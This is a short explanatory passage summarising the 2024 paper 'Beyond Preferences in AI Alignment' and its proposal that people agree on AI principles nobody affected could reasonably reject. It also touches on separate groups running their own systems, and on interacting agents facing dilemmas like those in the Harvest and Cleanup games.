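*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that instead of having their preferences added up, people should agree on principles for an AI system that nobody affected could reasonably reject. People who disagree about an issue may still accept the same rules for an assistant that discusses it. If they can't agree even on the rules, and their systems hardly affect anyone else, then according to the paper not much is lost if each group runs its own. Groups whose systems do affect each other would still have to agree, or their separate agents would face the same dilemmas as the players in Harvest and Cleanup.
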